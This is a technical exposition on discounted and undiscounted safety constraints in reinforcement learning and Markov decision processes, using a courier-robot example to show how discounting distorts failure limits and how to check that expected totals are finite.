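*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers tasks of bounded length with a pass-or-fail reward at the end. If the set of policies is finite and the discount factor is close enough to 1, some optimal policy maximises the probability of success and, among the policies that do so, has the shortest successful runs on average. The threshold above which the optimal policy no longer changes is called the Blackwell discount factor. It is 52/53 for the courier's choice between the two routes, but Dewanto and Gallagher warn that it is hard to determine in general. A discount factor below the threshold can give the wrong policy, and raising the factor slows learning.

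Tasks with no natural end provide the best reason to discount. Suppose a patrol robot drives forever and has a fixed probability $p$ of failing at each step. The probability that it eventually fails is 1 if $p$ is one in a million and 0 if $p$ is zero, and no finite amount of test driving can show that $p$ is exactly zero. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted failure cost, $p/(1-\gamma+\gamma p)$, differs by only about 0.0001 between the two cases, so a small error in $p$ causes a small error in the result.

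This sensitivity limits what a machine can learn. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) examines goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always avoid the stairs". It shows that, for goals with an infinite horizon, no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy with high probability after a number of trials that depends only on the size of the problem and the accuracy required. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) also traces the difficulty to small changes in probabilities. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) shows that a discounted version of the logic removes this difficulty.

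A task with a deadline still doesn't need discounting, because *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* also proves that finite-horizon goals are learnable in the required sense. Outside knowledge, such as a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, can also help.

### Repairing a discounted limit

An engineer might hope to keep these advantages and adjust the limit so that it still guarantees the intended failure probability. If no episode lasts longer than $H$ steps, every cost has a weight of at least $\gamma^H$, so the discounted total is at least $\gamma^H$ times the undiscounted one. It follows that

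$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, d(X_t,A_t)\right] \le \gamma^H b \quad\text{implies}\quad D(\pi) \le b.$$

Multiplying the limit by $\gamma^H$ is therefore safe but strict. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 500$, the factor is 0.0066, which turns a limit of 2% into one of 0.013%. If the risk is spread evenly along the corridor, only policies that fail in less than about 0.07% of episodes would pass, so the test would be 30 times stricter than the operator intended. The factor has to be this small to guarantee the original limit even if all the failures happen at the last step.

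Paternain and colleagues reach the same factor for tasks that continue indefinitely. They limit the expected discounted number of steps outside a safe set to $\gamma^H\delta$, and prove that the robot then stays inside it up to step $H$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This guarantee does not cover later steps. To ensure that the limit can be met, they assume that some policy has a probability of at most $\gamma^H(1-\gamma)\delta$ of ever leaving the set. With $\delta = 0.02$ and the numbers above, this bound is about 1.3 in a million.

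The undiscounted theorem for episodes is much simpler to apply than the discounted one. Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to $\delta$ guarantees safety for the whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$, with no power of $\gamma$ in the bound. This limit can still be conservative if the robot spends several steps outside the safe set. Counting only the entry into an absorbing failure state avoids this problem.

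Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a milder adjustment as part of a training method for robots. Every episode runs from step 0 to a fixed step $H$, and the probability of leaving the safe set should be at most $\delta$. A step in an unsafe state costs $1 - \delta/(H+1)$, a step in a safe state costs $-\delta/(H+1)$, and the expected discounted total must not exceed zero. This amounts to multiplying the limit $\delta$ by the average discount weight of a step, rather than by the smallest.

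At $\gamma = 1$ this constraint guarantees the intended limit exactly. For smaller $\gamma$, Mestres and colleagues prove that the probability of leaving the safe set is at most $\delta + \varepsilon$, where

$$\varepsilon = \delta\left(\frac{1}{H+1}\sum_{k=0}^{H}\gamma^{-k} - 1\right) \le \frac{\delta H(1-\gamma)}{2\gamma^H}.$$

Describing the possible violation as of order $\delta H(1-\gamma)$ is right for a fixed $H$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but the $\gamma^H$ in the bound's denominator matters for long episodes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $H = 500$ and $\delta = 0.02$, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.58, so the guarantee allows the robot to leave the safe set in $\delta + \varepsilon$, or about 60%, of episodes. A tighter proof would not help, because a policy that is safe until the last step and then fails with probability 0.6 satisfies the constraint. The guaranteed limit falls to 2.6% at $\gamma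 = 0.999$ and 2.05% at $\gamma = 0.9999$.

The adjustment works better when failures occur earlier. It lowers the discounted limit from 2% to about 0.4%, low enough to reject both the corridor (1.95%) and the route that fails at step 300 (0.98%). If each failure is counted once and the chance of failing is the same at every step, the adjusted limit matches the intended one exactly. Whether the adjustment protects the operator therefore depends on when failures occur, which is hard to know before training.

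Mestres and colleagues also give a smaller allowance per step that restores the exact guarantee for any $\gamma$. Over the whole episode, this allowance limits the discounted number of unsafe steps to $\gamma^H\delta$, the same severe limit as before. In their experiments, they kept $\gamma$ below 1 and used a smoothed cost that encourages the robot to stay away from the edge of the safe set, because the combination performed better. They acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed. The corridor's length is realistic for such work, since their humanoid robot makes 50 decisions a second in ten-second episodes.

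If all episodes have the same length, another option is to apply the cost only at the final step. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives each agent a reward on the final step that depends on whether the whole episode met its goal. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, its undiscounted average is exactly the probability of success. Discounting multiplies every such reward by the same power of $\gamma$, so the ranking of policies is unchanged and a limit scaled by that power is exact. The drawback is that the learner gets no signal of failure until the end, and that signal is 150 times weaker than before. If some episodes end early, the weights differ again and the distortion returns.

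Discounting does not weaken a limit of zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) points out that when costs are never negative, a discounted total of zero means that the policy almost surely never enters an unsafe state, since every discount weight is positive. It recommends this limit for hard safety requirements, arguing that any positive limit is an arbitrary choice of acceptable risk. However, some tasks cannot be done under a limit of zero. Both of the courier's routes can wreck the robot, so the only policy with no failures is one that never attempts a delivery. Discounting also makes the limit harder to check, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ a discounted cost of 0.0001 looks like zero but could come from a 1.5% chance of failure at step 500.

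### When each criterion fits

A constant discount factor is the right model if the task has an exit that has no cost and is equally likely after every step. If the courier's customer cancels the order with probability 1% after each unsuccessful attempt, the discounted figures for the slow route are correct predictions: 4.8% failures, 91.3% deliveries and 3.8% cancellations. Adding "quit" as an absorbing state may still be clearer, because the operator can then assign a cost to a cancellation.

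In practice, the chance that an episode ends is often not constant. Dewanto and Gallagher note that a constant discount factor may be inaccurate if termination depends on the state or the action. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) studies episodes that an outside observer may stop, with a probability that depends on the cost accumulated so far. It adds that cost to the state and uses the resulting probability of continuing as a state-dependent discount factor.

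The exit rate may also be constant but unknown. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) averages over a gamma-distributed belief about the rate and obtains the weight $(1+t/\beta)^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the parameters of the belief. This weight eventually falls more slowly than $\gamma^t$ for any fixed $\gamma < 1$, so a late failure keeps more of its weight. Both refinements model exits from the task, so neither is a reason to discount a task that has no exits.

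For a task that never ends, a discounted limit is at least finite and can distinguish between policies. A limit on the probability of failure within a fixed period, such as one shift, is often easier to explain, but it requires the state to include the time.

Carpin and colleagues object to discounting in missions that end, because costs do not shrink over time. This objection is most convincing for irreversible harm, since a wrecked robot is just as expensive to replace at step 300 as at step 1. It is weaker for money spent over many years, because interest is a reason to discount.

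The objective and the limit can use different criteria. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) discounts the reward but not the probability of reaching an unsafe state, although a stationary policy may not be enough in that case. The implementations in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) train their value functions on discounted targets but evaluate policies by undiscounted totals over 1,000 steps.

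Without a discount, the modeller must make sure that episodes end. Carpin and colleagues assume that an absorbing state can be reached from every other state, whichever action the policy picks in each state. The courier example meets this condition if the courier can only choose between its two routes, but not if it may also wait. Even when the condition holds, an episode can last arbitrarily long, so they add a time-out to get a problem they can solve, then bound the error the time-out causes.

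## Checking that every expected total is finite

The condition that Carpin and colleagues impose applies to every way of assigning actions to states. A model with 100 states and two actions in each has $2^{100}$ such assignments, about $10^{30}$, which is too many to test one by one. Three procedures can check all policies at once: a search of the model's graph, a calculation of the longest expected episode, and a table with one number for each state.

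### Transient, absorbing and contracting models

Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of non-absorbing states. As before, a transient model has a finite expected number of visits to each state in $\mathcal{X}$, and an absorbing model has a finite expected time in $\mathcal{X}$ as a whole. Both conditions must hold for every policy and every starting state, including policies that use the whole history. In a *contracting* model, there are weights $\mu(x) \ge 1$ and a number $\xi < 1$ such that, for every $x$ in $\mathcal{X}$ and every action $a$,

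$$\sum_{y \in \mathcal{X}} P(y \mid x,a)\,\mu(y) \le \xi\,\mu(x).$$

The time spent in $\mathcal{X}$ is the sum of the visits to its states, so every absorbing model is transient. The converse holds when $\mathcal{X}$ is finite, because a finite sum of finite numbers is finite, but it can fail when $\mathcal{X}$ is infinite. For example, if a modeller lets the courier robot wait at the depot and adds an unbounded step counter to the state, the robot can visit each state at most once, so the model is transient. It is not absorbing, because a robot that always waits never finishes.

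A contracting model is always absorbing. If absorbing states have weight zero, the expected weight after $t$ steps is at most $\xi^t \mu(x)$. Every other state has weight at least 1, so the probability that the episode is still running after $t$ steps is also at most $\xi^t \mu(x)$. Summing over all $t$ bounds the expected length by $\mu(x)/(1-\xi)$.

To get from absorbing to contracting, let $\tau(x)$ be the largest expected length from $x$ over all policies. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau note that this supremum is finite in any absorbing model. One option from $x$ is to take action $a$ and then make the episode last as long as possible, so

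$$\tau(x) \ge 1 + \sum_{y \in \mathcal{X}} P(y \mid x,a)\,\tau(y).$$

With finitely many states, $\tau$ has a maximum $\tau_{\max}$. The sum is at most $\tau(x) - 1$, which is at most $(1 - 1/\tau_{\max})\,\tau(x)$, so $\tau$ can serve as the weights. This step can also fail for infinite $\mathcal{X}$. If an episode in state $n$ ends with probability $1/n$ at each step and otherwise stays there, its expected length is $n$. But $\xi$ would have to be at least $1 - 1/n$ for every $n$, which is impossible for $\xi < 1$.

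Finitely many actions bring a further simplification: it is enough that every deterministic stationary policy finishes. With infinitely many, it is not. Suppose the courier has a speed dial with settings $k = 2, 3, 4, \dots$, and an attempt at setting $k$ ends the episode with probability $1/k^2$. Any fixed setting finishes in $k^2$ steps on average. A robot that turns the dial up one notch after each step keeps going for ever with probability

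$$\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac19\right)\left(1-\tfrac1{16}\right)\cdots = \tfrac12.$$

The rest of this section assumes finitely many states and actions unless it mentions otherwise.

### Testing a single policy

Fix a stationary policy $\pi$ and let $Q$ be its matrix of transition probabilities among the non-absorbing states:

$$Q(x,y) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,P(y \mid x,a).$$

No row sums to more than 1, and whatever a row lacks is the chance of absorption at that step. The entry of $Q^t$ for $x$ and $y$ is the probability that an episode from $x$ is in $y$ after $t$ steps. Three statements about $Q$ are then equivalent:

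1. Its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1.
2. The series $I + Q + Q^2 + \cdots$ converges.
3. The matrix $I - Q$ has an inverse, whose entries are the finite expected numbers of visits.

The proof rests on the identity

$$(I-Q)(I + Q + \cdots + Q^t) = I - Q^{t+1}.$$

If the spectral radius of $Q$ is below 1, the powers of $Q$ shrink to zero and the series converges to $(I-Q)^{-1}$. Each entry of this inverse is an expected number of visits, because it sums the probabilities of being in a given state at each time. Conversely, if $I-Q$ is invertible, the spectral radius is below 1. It cannot exceed 1, because no row of $Q$ sums to more than 1. If it were exactly 1, then 1 would be an eigenvalue of $Q$ by the Perron–Frobenius theorem for non-negative matrices, and $I-Q$ would have no inverse.

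For the courier, $Q$ is a single number, 0.5 for always-fast and 0.8 for always-slow. The inverses of $I - Q$ are therefore $1/0.5 = 2$ and $1/0.2 = 5$, which match the expected visits found earlier. If we bring back the "wait" action, which leaves the courier at the depot, then always-wait has $Q = 1$ and $I - Q = 0$, which has no inverse.

The existence of an inverse proves finiteness only because the entries of $Q$ are probabilities. Feinberg and Huang also allow "transition rates" that sum to more than 1, as in a population where one individual can have several offspring. With $Q = 2$, the inverse of $1 - Q$ exists but equals $-1$, which cannot be a number of visits, and the series diverges. Such models therefore require a check of the spectral radius or the sign of the inverse.

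A model with two non-absorbing states shows why the definition of a contracting model needs weights. Suppose the robot uses only the fast route but must first spend a step at a loading bay, and an attempt that neither delivers nor fails sends it back there. With the bay listed first and the depot second,

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I-Q)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

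The row sums of the inverse give an expected length of 4 steps from the bay and 3 from the depot. An episode cannot end on the step from the bay, so one update of the value estimates need not reduce the largest error. *Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration* (2026) describes this as true in general. The undiscounted update never increases the largest error, but it is guaranteed to reduce it only when the states are suitably weighted. With the lengths 4 and 3 as weights, the expected next weight is 3 from the bay and 2 from the depot, which is at most 3/4 of the current weight in either state. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) considers several steps together. From either state, an episode ends within two steps with probability at least 0.5, so two updates at least halve the largest error.

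A stationary policy that is certain to finish also finishes in finite expected time, but a non-stationary policy may not. For example, a courier that is allowed to wait could draw a positive integer $n$ with probability $1/(n(n+1))$, wait $n$ steps and then take the fast route. It reaches an absorbing state with probability 1, but its expected wait is infinite.

### Searching the graph

If some policy can avoid absorption for ever, there must be a part of the model where it can stay. An *end component* is a set of states, with at least one action for each, such that these actions never lead out of the set and can lead from any state in it to any other. Absorbing states are end components too, so the search must exclude them. A simple deletion procedure decides whether there are any others:

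1. List the non-absorbing states that the process can reach from its possible starting states, with all their actions.
2. Delete every action that has a positive probability of leaving the current list.
3. Delete every state that has no actions left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

If any states remain, the remaining actions keep the process among them forever, and these states contain an end component. If none remain, the model is absorbing, because every action in a deleted state has a positive probability of leading to an absorbing state or to a state deleted earlier. Let $\delta$ be the smallest of these probabilities and $n$ the number of states on the initial list. At most $n$ such moves in a row end the episode, so under any policy it ends within $n$ steps with probability at least $\delta^n$, and its expected length is at most $n/\delta^n$.

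When the courier has only the two routes, both actions can lead out of the depot, so the procedure deletes them and then the depot. With $n = 1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the bound is 5, which is exact here. In larger models the bound is usually far too high (with 50 states and the same $\delta$ it exceeds $10^{36}$), so it proves only that the length is finite. When "wait" is also available, the procedure deletes "fast" and "slow" but not "wait", so the depot remains and forms an end component with "wait".

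In a large model, the surviving states may contain several separate traps. To repair them one at a time, the modeller can split these states into *maximal end components*. Within an end component, some policy can get from any state to any other with probability 1, and a maximal one is not part of any larger end component. *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (2018) explains that maximal end components generalise both the strongly connected components of an ordinary graph, where every point can reach every other, and the closed recurrent sets of a Markov chain. *Symbolic Algorithms for Graphs and Markov Decision Processes with Fairness Objectives* (2018) sets out the basic algorithm, which takes the strongly connected components as candidates, removes the states from which chance can lead out of a candidate, and splits what is left into strongly connected components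 again. *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (2019) achieves an expected running time almost proportional to the number of transitions by updating the components after each removal instead of recomputing them. For models too large to list state by state, symbolic algorithms work with compressed descriptions of sets of states, and *INTERLEAVE* (2025) offers a faster symbolic algorithm.

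The graph search checks only which transitions have non-zero probability. Errors in estimating the courier's 0.45 or 0.19 therefore do not matter, but errors about which transitions are possible do. If a modeller estimates probabilities from logged trips and the log contains no exit from some state, the estimate of zero can create a false end component. The common remedy of adding a small probability to every transition can hide a real one. The search also ignores how unlikely an exit is. If "wait" ended the episode with probability one in a million, the model would pass, although an episode could last a million steps on average.

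### Computing the longest expected episode

The size of $\tau$ reveals such a problem. The longest expected length satisfies

$$\tau(x) = \max_a \left[1 + \sum_{y \in \mathcal{X}} P(y \mid x,a)\,\tau(y)\right],$$

and dynamic programming can compute it by starting from zero and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. After $k$ rounds, the result is the largest expected number of steps among the first $k$. For the courier, the sequence is 1, 1.8, 2.44, 2.95 and so on, which approaches 5. The maximum always comes from the slow route, the one that keeps the robot at the depot more often. With "wait", the sequence is 1, 2, 3, 4 and continues without limit.

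Iteration alone cannot always distinguish a very large $\tau$ from an infinite one. After 1,000 rounds, a "wait" action that ends the episode with probability one in a million gives 999.5, and one that never ends it gives 1,000. A linear program avoids this difficulty:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_{x} w(x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w(x) \ge 1 + \sum_{y \in \mathcal{X}} P(y \mid x,a)\,w(y) \text{ for all } x, a.$$

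Its solution is $w = \tau$ if the model is transient, and it has no solution otherwise. The courier's constraints are $w \ge 1 + 0.5w$ and $w \ge 1 + 0.8w$, which simplify to $w \ge 2$ and $w \ge 5$, so the minimum is 5. The "wait" action adds the constraint $w \ge 1 + w$, which no number satisfies.

The dual of this program, an equivalent one in terms of expected visits, also shows what went wrong. It maximises the total number of visits subject to the balance equations. If $n_f$, $n_s$ and $n_w$ are the visits to the depot with each action, the courier's balance is

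$$n_f + n_s + n_w = 1 + 0.5\,n_f + 0.8\,n_s + n_w.$$

$n_w$ cancels, so it can grow without limit. A solver would return an "unbounded" status and can also return the direction of growth, which here contains only "wait". In a larger model, a policy can keep visiting the state-action pairs in that direction forever.

According to Feinberg and Huang, a procedure that Veinott credited to Eric Denardo checks transience in strongly polynomial time. This means the number of arithmetic operations depends on the numbers of states and actions but not on the size of the probabilities.

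The maximum average length $\tau_{\max}$ also helps in choosing a time limit for simulations. From any state, an episode is still running after $2\tau_{\max}$ steps with probability at most one half, because otherwise its average length would exceed $\tau_{\max}$. The same bound applies to the remaining episodes over each further $2\tau_{\max}$ steps. For the courier, at most half of episodes are still running after 10 steps and at most one in 1,024 after 100, whatever the policy. The bound is loose, since even under the always-slow policy only 11% are still running after 10 steps.

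### Finding a weight for each state

Any finite *weight function* $w$ that satisfies the linear program's constraints proves that the model is absorbing, so computing $\tau$ exactly is unnecessary. Applying the inequality at each step shows that $w(x)$ is at least the expected length under every policy. For the courier, $w = 6$ works as well as 5, since $6 \ge 1 + 0.8 \times 6 = 5.8$. If "wait" is allowed, no finite value works, because the constraint would require $w \ge 1 + w$.

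An engineer can sometimes write down such a function without solving anything. For example, if a robot in a corridor moves one cell closer to the exit with probability at least 0.6 and one cell away with probability at most 0.2, whatever action it takes, then its distance $d$ from the exit falls by at least 0.4 cells per step on average. The function $w(d) = 2.5d$ therefore falls by at least 1 per step on average, as required, so a robot that starts 40 cells away needs at most 100 steps on average to reach the exit. A colleague can verify this bound by checking one inequality for each state and action.

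In control theory, a Lyapunov function is a function that falls on average as a system runs. Altman's 1998 paper, *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, uses "uniform Lyapunov functions" for constrained models with infinitely many states.

The 1 in the inequality is the cost of a step when time is the cost. Replacing it with another non-negative cost gives a bound on that cost's total. For the courier's failure cost, a non-negative $w$ must satisfy

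$$w \ge 0.05 + 0.5w, \qquad w \ge 0.01 + 0.8w, \qquad w \ge 0 + w,$$

where the last condition comes from "wait". The smallest solution is 0.10, so no policy fails in more than 10% of episodes, even if it may wait. The failure total is finite although the time total is not. For a single policy, *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) gives a related result under its standing assumptions: a vector that does not increase when the policy's update is applied to it bounds the policy's cost, and also proves that the policy is proper.

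A weight function also makes the undiscounted updates contract. If $w_{\max}$ is its largest value, each update multiplies the largest error, measured relative to $w$, by at most $1 - 1/w_{\max}$. For the courier this factor is $1 - 1/5 = 0.8$, as before. *Optimal variance-reduced stochastic approximation in Banach spaces* (2022) uses the factor, with weights based on the time to termination, to analyse learning from samples. According to *Affine Monotonic and Risk-Sensitive Models in Dynamic Programming* (2016), one set of weights works for every policy if all policies are proper. Each proper policy has its own weights, but without a common set, the update that chooses the best action in each state need not contract.

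### Turning the total into a discounted one

Feinberg and Huang use the weight function to turn a transient model into a discounted one with the same optimal policies. They trace the idea to Alan Hoffman and Veinott. Let $K$ be the largest value of $w$. The new discount factor, costs and transition probabilities are

$$\beta = \frac{K-1}{K}, \qquad \tilde c(x,a) = \frac{c(x,a)}{w(x)}, \qquad \tilde P(y \mid x,a) = \frac{P(y \mid x,a)\,w(y)}{\beta\,w(x)}.$$

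Any remaining probability goes to a new absorbing state with no costs. The inequality for $w$ ensures that the new probabilities never sum to more than 1.

Along any path, the ratios $w(y)/w(x)$ cancel until only the last weight and the first are left. The new cost divides by the last weight, and the powers of $\beta$ cancel the discounting. Every policy's discounted total is therefore its original total divided by the weight of the starting state. For the courier, $w = K = 5$ and $\beta = 0.8$:

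| | fast | slow |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying, original model | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Chance of staying, new model | 0.625 | 1 |
| Time cost per attempt, new model | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Failure cost per attempt, new model | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Discounted time if always used | 0.4 | 1 |
| Discounted failure cost if always used | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Multiplying the last two rows by 5 gives 2 and 5 steps and failure probabilities of 10% and 5%, exactly as before. Applying a discount of 0.8 to the original model would have given the slow route a failure cost of about 2.8%. The reduction avoids this distortion because it raises the chance of staying to compensate for the discount.

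Feinberg and Huang treat problems without budgets, but the identity holds for every policy and every cost, so it also applies to problems with budgets. The courier's limit of 7% becomes a limit of 1.4% on the discounted failure cost. If the starting state is random, the modeller must also multiply each starting probability by the state's weight, rescale the results to sum to 1, and divide the budgets by the average starting weight.

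The reduction also lets us apply results about discounted models to total-cost models. For problems without budgets, Feinberg and Huang use it to bound the number of iterations in policy iteration, a method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. This number grows no faster than $(m-n)K\log K$, where $m$ is the number of state-action pairs and $n$ the number of states. The bound therefore rises with the longest expected episode, just as the bound for a discounted model rises when the discount factor approaches 1.

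The reduction also works for continuous state spaces, such as stock levels in a warehouse. The 2015 paper by Feinberg and Huang covers them if the probability of every fixed set of next states varies continuously, a condition that many inventory models do not meet. *Reduction of total-cost and average-cost MDPs with weakly continuous transition probabilities* (Feinberg and Huang, 2017) weakens this condition, requiring only that the average of any bounded continuous function of the next state vary continuously with the current state and action. Both papers replace the 1 in the inequality for $w$ with a function $V(x) \ge 1$ and require $w(x) \le K\,V(x)$. Expected lengths may then grow without limit across states, as long as they grow no faster than $V$.

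### What finite totals guarantee

If each step costs at most $c_{\max}$, every policy's expected total from state $x$ is at most $c_{\max}\,\tau(x)$. For example, a courier that uses at most 3% of its battery per attempt uses at most 15% per episode on average, whatever mix of the two routes it takes.

The equations for these totals also have a single solution. For one policy, this is $(I-Q)^{-1}c$, where $c$ lists the policy's expected cost in each state. For the best policy without budgets, uniqueness follows from the contraction. With the "wait" action, the solution is no longer unique, as the earlier equation for the delivery probability showed. Bertsekas (2017), in *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, finds that with non-negative costs, the smallest solution in a suitable class of functions is the best cost over all policies, and the largest is the best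 cost over policies that finish in finite expected time. The standard iteration can approach either, depending on its starting point.

With budgets, finiteness ensures that an optimal policy exists if any policy meets them. Chow and colleagues, who draw on Altman's theory, state that the constrained problem has a solution exactly when its linear program over expected visits is feasible, and that the solution yields an optimal stationary policy. The visits of all policies form a closed set, because linear equations and inequalities describe it, and a bounded one, because they sum to at most the longest expected length. A linear objective always reaches its minimum on such a set. For the courier, it is the line segment

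$$0.5\,n_f + 0.2\,n_s = 1, \qquad n_f, n_s \ge 0,$$

which runs from two fast attempts to five slow ones. A failure budget of 7% leaves part of the segment, so an optimum exists. A budget of 4% leaves nothing, because every point on the segment has a failure probability of at least 5%. Finite totals therefore do not guarantee that the limits are achievable.

Transience is not always necessary. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Total Expected Cost Criteria* extends the linear program to models with any structure, provided that every step has a strictly positive cost. *Expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints* assumes neither a transient model nor non-negative costs, and shows that, under technical conditions, an optimal solution of the linear program still yields an optimal stationary policy. With infinitely many states, however, the balance equations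 can have "phantom" solutions that are not the visits of any policy, even in an absorbing model. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau give an example, and in their setting a stronger condition, uniform absorption, keeps the set of visits compact.

### Costs that can be negative

Some models subtract gains from costs, for example by charging the courier 1 per step and crediting it 3 for a delivery. Always-fast then has an expected cost of 2 and an expected gain of $3 \times 0.9 = 2.7$, for a net total of $-0.7$. Always-slow has a net total of $5 - 2.85 = 2.15$. The subtraction is well defined because the expected cost and expected gain are both finite.

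If the positive and negative parts are both infinite, the total is undefined. Suppose a robot shuttles forever between two stations, with a cost of 1 on each outward trip and −1 on each return. Its running total alternates between 1 and 0. Grouping each outward trip with the return that follows gives a total of 0, but leaving the first trip out of the grouping and pairing each return with the next outward trip gives 1. Averaging the running total over time gives 0.5. An optimiser cannot compare this policy with another without a convention for choosing among these values.

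If only one part is infinite, the total is well defined but equals plus or minus infinity. A policy with an infinite total cost cannot meet any budget, and one with an infinite gain makes the minimisation meaningless. In *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, Lee and Ryu (2025) therefore require both parts to be finite for every policy and starting state. They note that this holds when a language model is trained with a single finite reward at the end of the text.

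Lee and Ryu's assumption is weaker than transience because it allows a policy to run forever. It still implies that the expected reward is zero in every state that a policy is certain to keep returning to, since any other amount would accumulate without limit. The courier with a "wait" action satisfies the assumption for the failure cost but not for the time cost. Lee and Ryu compute values from the matrix of transitions among the states that the policy eventually leaves for good, whose spectral radius is always below 1. A small change in the policy can change which states these are and make the value jump, which matters for methods that learn by adjusting the policy gradually.

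In a finite transient model, both parts are at most $\tau(x)$ times the largest absolute cost of a step, so a modeller who has checked $\tau$ need not check the signs separately. James and Collins likewise use transient policies to analyse costs of either sign, because much of the general theory of total cost requires all costs to have the same sign. Unbounded costs need a further condition. *Some contributions to Markov decision processes* (Chu, 2015) studies constrained absorbing models with such costs and uses a weight function to limit how fast the costs grow. In Feinberg and Huang's version, the absolute cost of a step in state $x$ is at most $\bar c\,V(x)$ for some constant $\bar c$, so every expected total from $x$ is at most $\bar c\,K\,V(x)$ in absolute value.

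## When some policies never finish: constrained stochastic shortest paths

The checks for finite totals reject any model in which some policy can run forever, which is often too strict. A model in which a courier may wait at the depot fails the checks, even though waiting forever makes no sense when the goal is to save time. In a *stochastic shortest path problem*, the goal is to reach an absorbing state at the lowest total cost. Policies that never reach one are allowed, provided that they are too costly to be optimal. Adding budgets on other costs makes this a *constrained* stochastic shortest path problem.

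### Two assumptions that replace transience

A stationary policy is *proper* if it reaches an absorbing state with probability 1 from every starting state, and *improper* otherwise. In 1991, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, showed that two assumptions can replace the requirement that every policy finishes:

- **Reachability:** at least one stationary policy is proper.
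- **Infinite cost:** every improper stationary policy has an infinite expected cost from at least one state.

On a road map, where nothing is random, reachability means that every junction has a route to the destination. The infinite-cost assumption means that every loop has a positive total cost. A single road may have a negative cost, for example because a downhill stretch recharges the battery, as long as the rest of any loop containing it more than offsets that gain.

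If each state has finitely many actions, these assumptions guarantee that some proper stationary policy is optimal and that the optimal costs are the only solution of *Bellman's equation*. This equation sets each state's value to the minimum, over its actions, of the action's cost plus the expected value of the next state. Value iteration, which repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation, converges to the optimal costs from any initial guess. Policy iteration also works if it starts from a proper policy.

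The proof of uniqueness shows what the infinite-cost assumption contributes. Suppose that some finite values $v$ solve the equation, and let a policy choose a minimising action in every state. Applying the equation $t$ times gives

$$v(x) = \text{expected cost of the first } t \text{ steps} + \text{expected value of } v \text{ after } t \text{ steps}.$$

The last term stays bounded. If the policy were improper, the expected cost would grow without limit from some state, which contradicts the finite value on the left. The policy is therefore proper, and $v$ is its expected cost. The same equation makes $v$ a lower bound on the cost of every other proper policy. Two solutions would each be a lower bound on the other, so they must be equal.

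The assumptions do not guarantee speed. Let the courier minimise its expected number of steps, with waiting counted as a step. Value iteration then replaces the depot's value $v$ with

$$\min\{\,1+0.5v,\;\; 1+0.8v,\;\; 1+v\,\}.$$

If the initial guess is $-100$, waiting has the lowest estimated cost, and the value rises by 1 per round until it reaches zero after 100 rounds. After that, its distance to the correct value of 2 halves every round. An initial guess of zero or more avoids the slow phase here. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give a similar example to show that the update need not be a contraction when improper policies exist.

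*Efficient Constraint Generation for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2024) states both assumptions for a single initial state. It also requires every action to have a positive cost, which rules out zero-cost loops. Fixing the initial state also suits constrained problems, because a budget applies from a particular initial state.

In the constrained problem, the infinite-cost assumption applies to the *primary* cost, the one being minimised. The budgeted costs may remain finite under a policy that never finishes. If a courier waits forever, its failure probability is zero, so the policy meets every failure budget and is excluded only because its expected time is infinite.

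Once there are budgets, reachability requires a proper policy that meets all of them. Always-slow meets the courier's 7% limit on failures, but no proper policy meets a 3% limit, because every policy that is certain to finish fails in at least 5% of episodes. A policy that might never finish has an infinite expected time, so no policy can meet the 3% limit with a finite expected time.

### A courier that can wait for free

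Suppose the operator insists on the 3% limit but no longer cares about time, and wants as many deliveries as possible. Waiting then adds nothing to either the objective or the total counted against the limit.

Consider a stationary policy that picks "fast" with probability $p$, "slow" with probability $q$ and "wait" otherwise. If $p+q$ is positive, the robot keeps making attempts until one ends the episode, and its failure probability is

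$$\frac{0.05p+0.01q}{0.5p+0.2q}.$$

The failure probability lies between 5% and 10% unless $p$ and $q$ are both zero, in which case it is zero. Waiting 999 times out of 1,000 postpones the risk without reducing it. Always waiting is therefore the only stationary policy within the budget, and it delivers nothing.

A robot that remembers one coin toss can do much better. At the start, it chooses the slow route with probability 0.6 and keeps to it until the episode ends. Otherwise it waits forever. It fails in $0.6 \times 5\% = 3\%$ of episodes and delivers in $0.6 \times 95\% = 57\%$. No policy that fails in at most 3% of episodes can deliver more often, because a slow attempt is 19 times as likely to deliver as to fail, and a fast attempt only nine times. The delivery probability is therefore at most $19 \times 0.03 = 0.57$.

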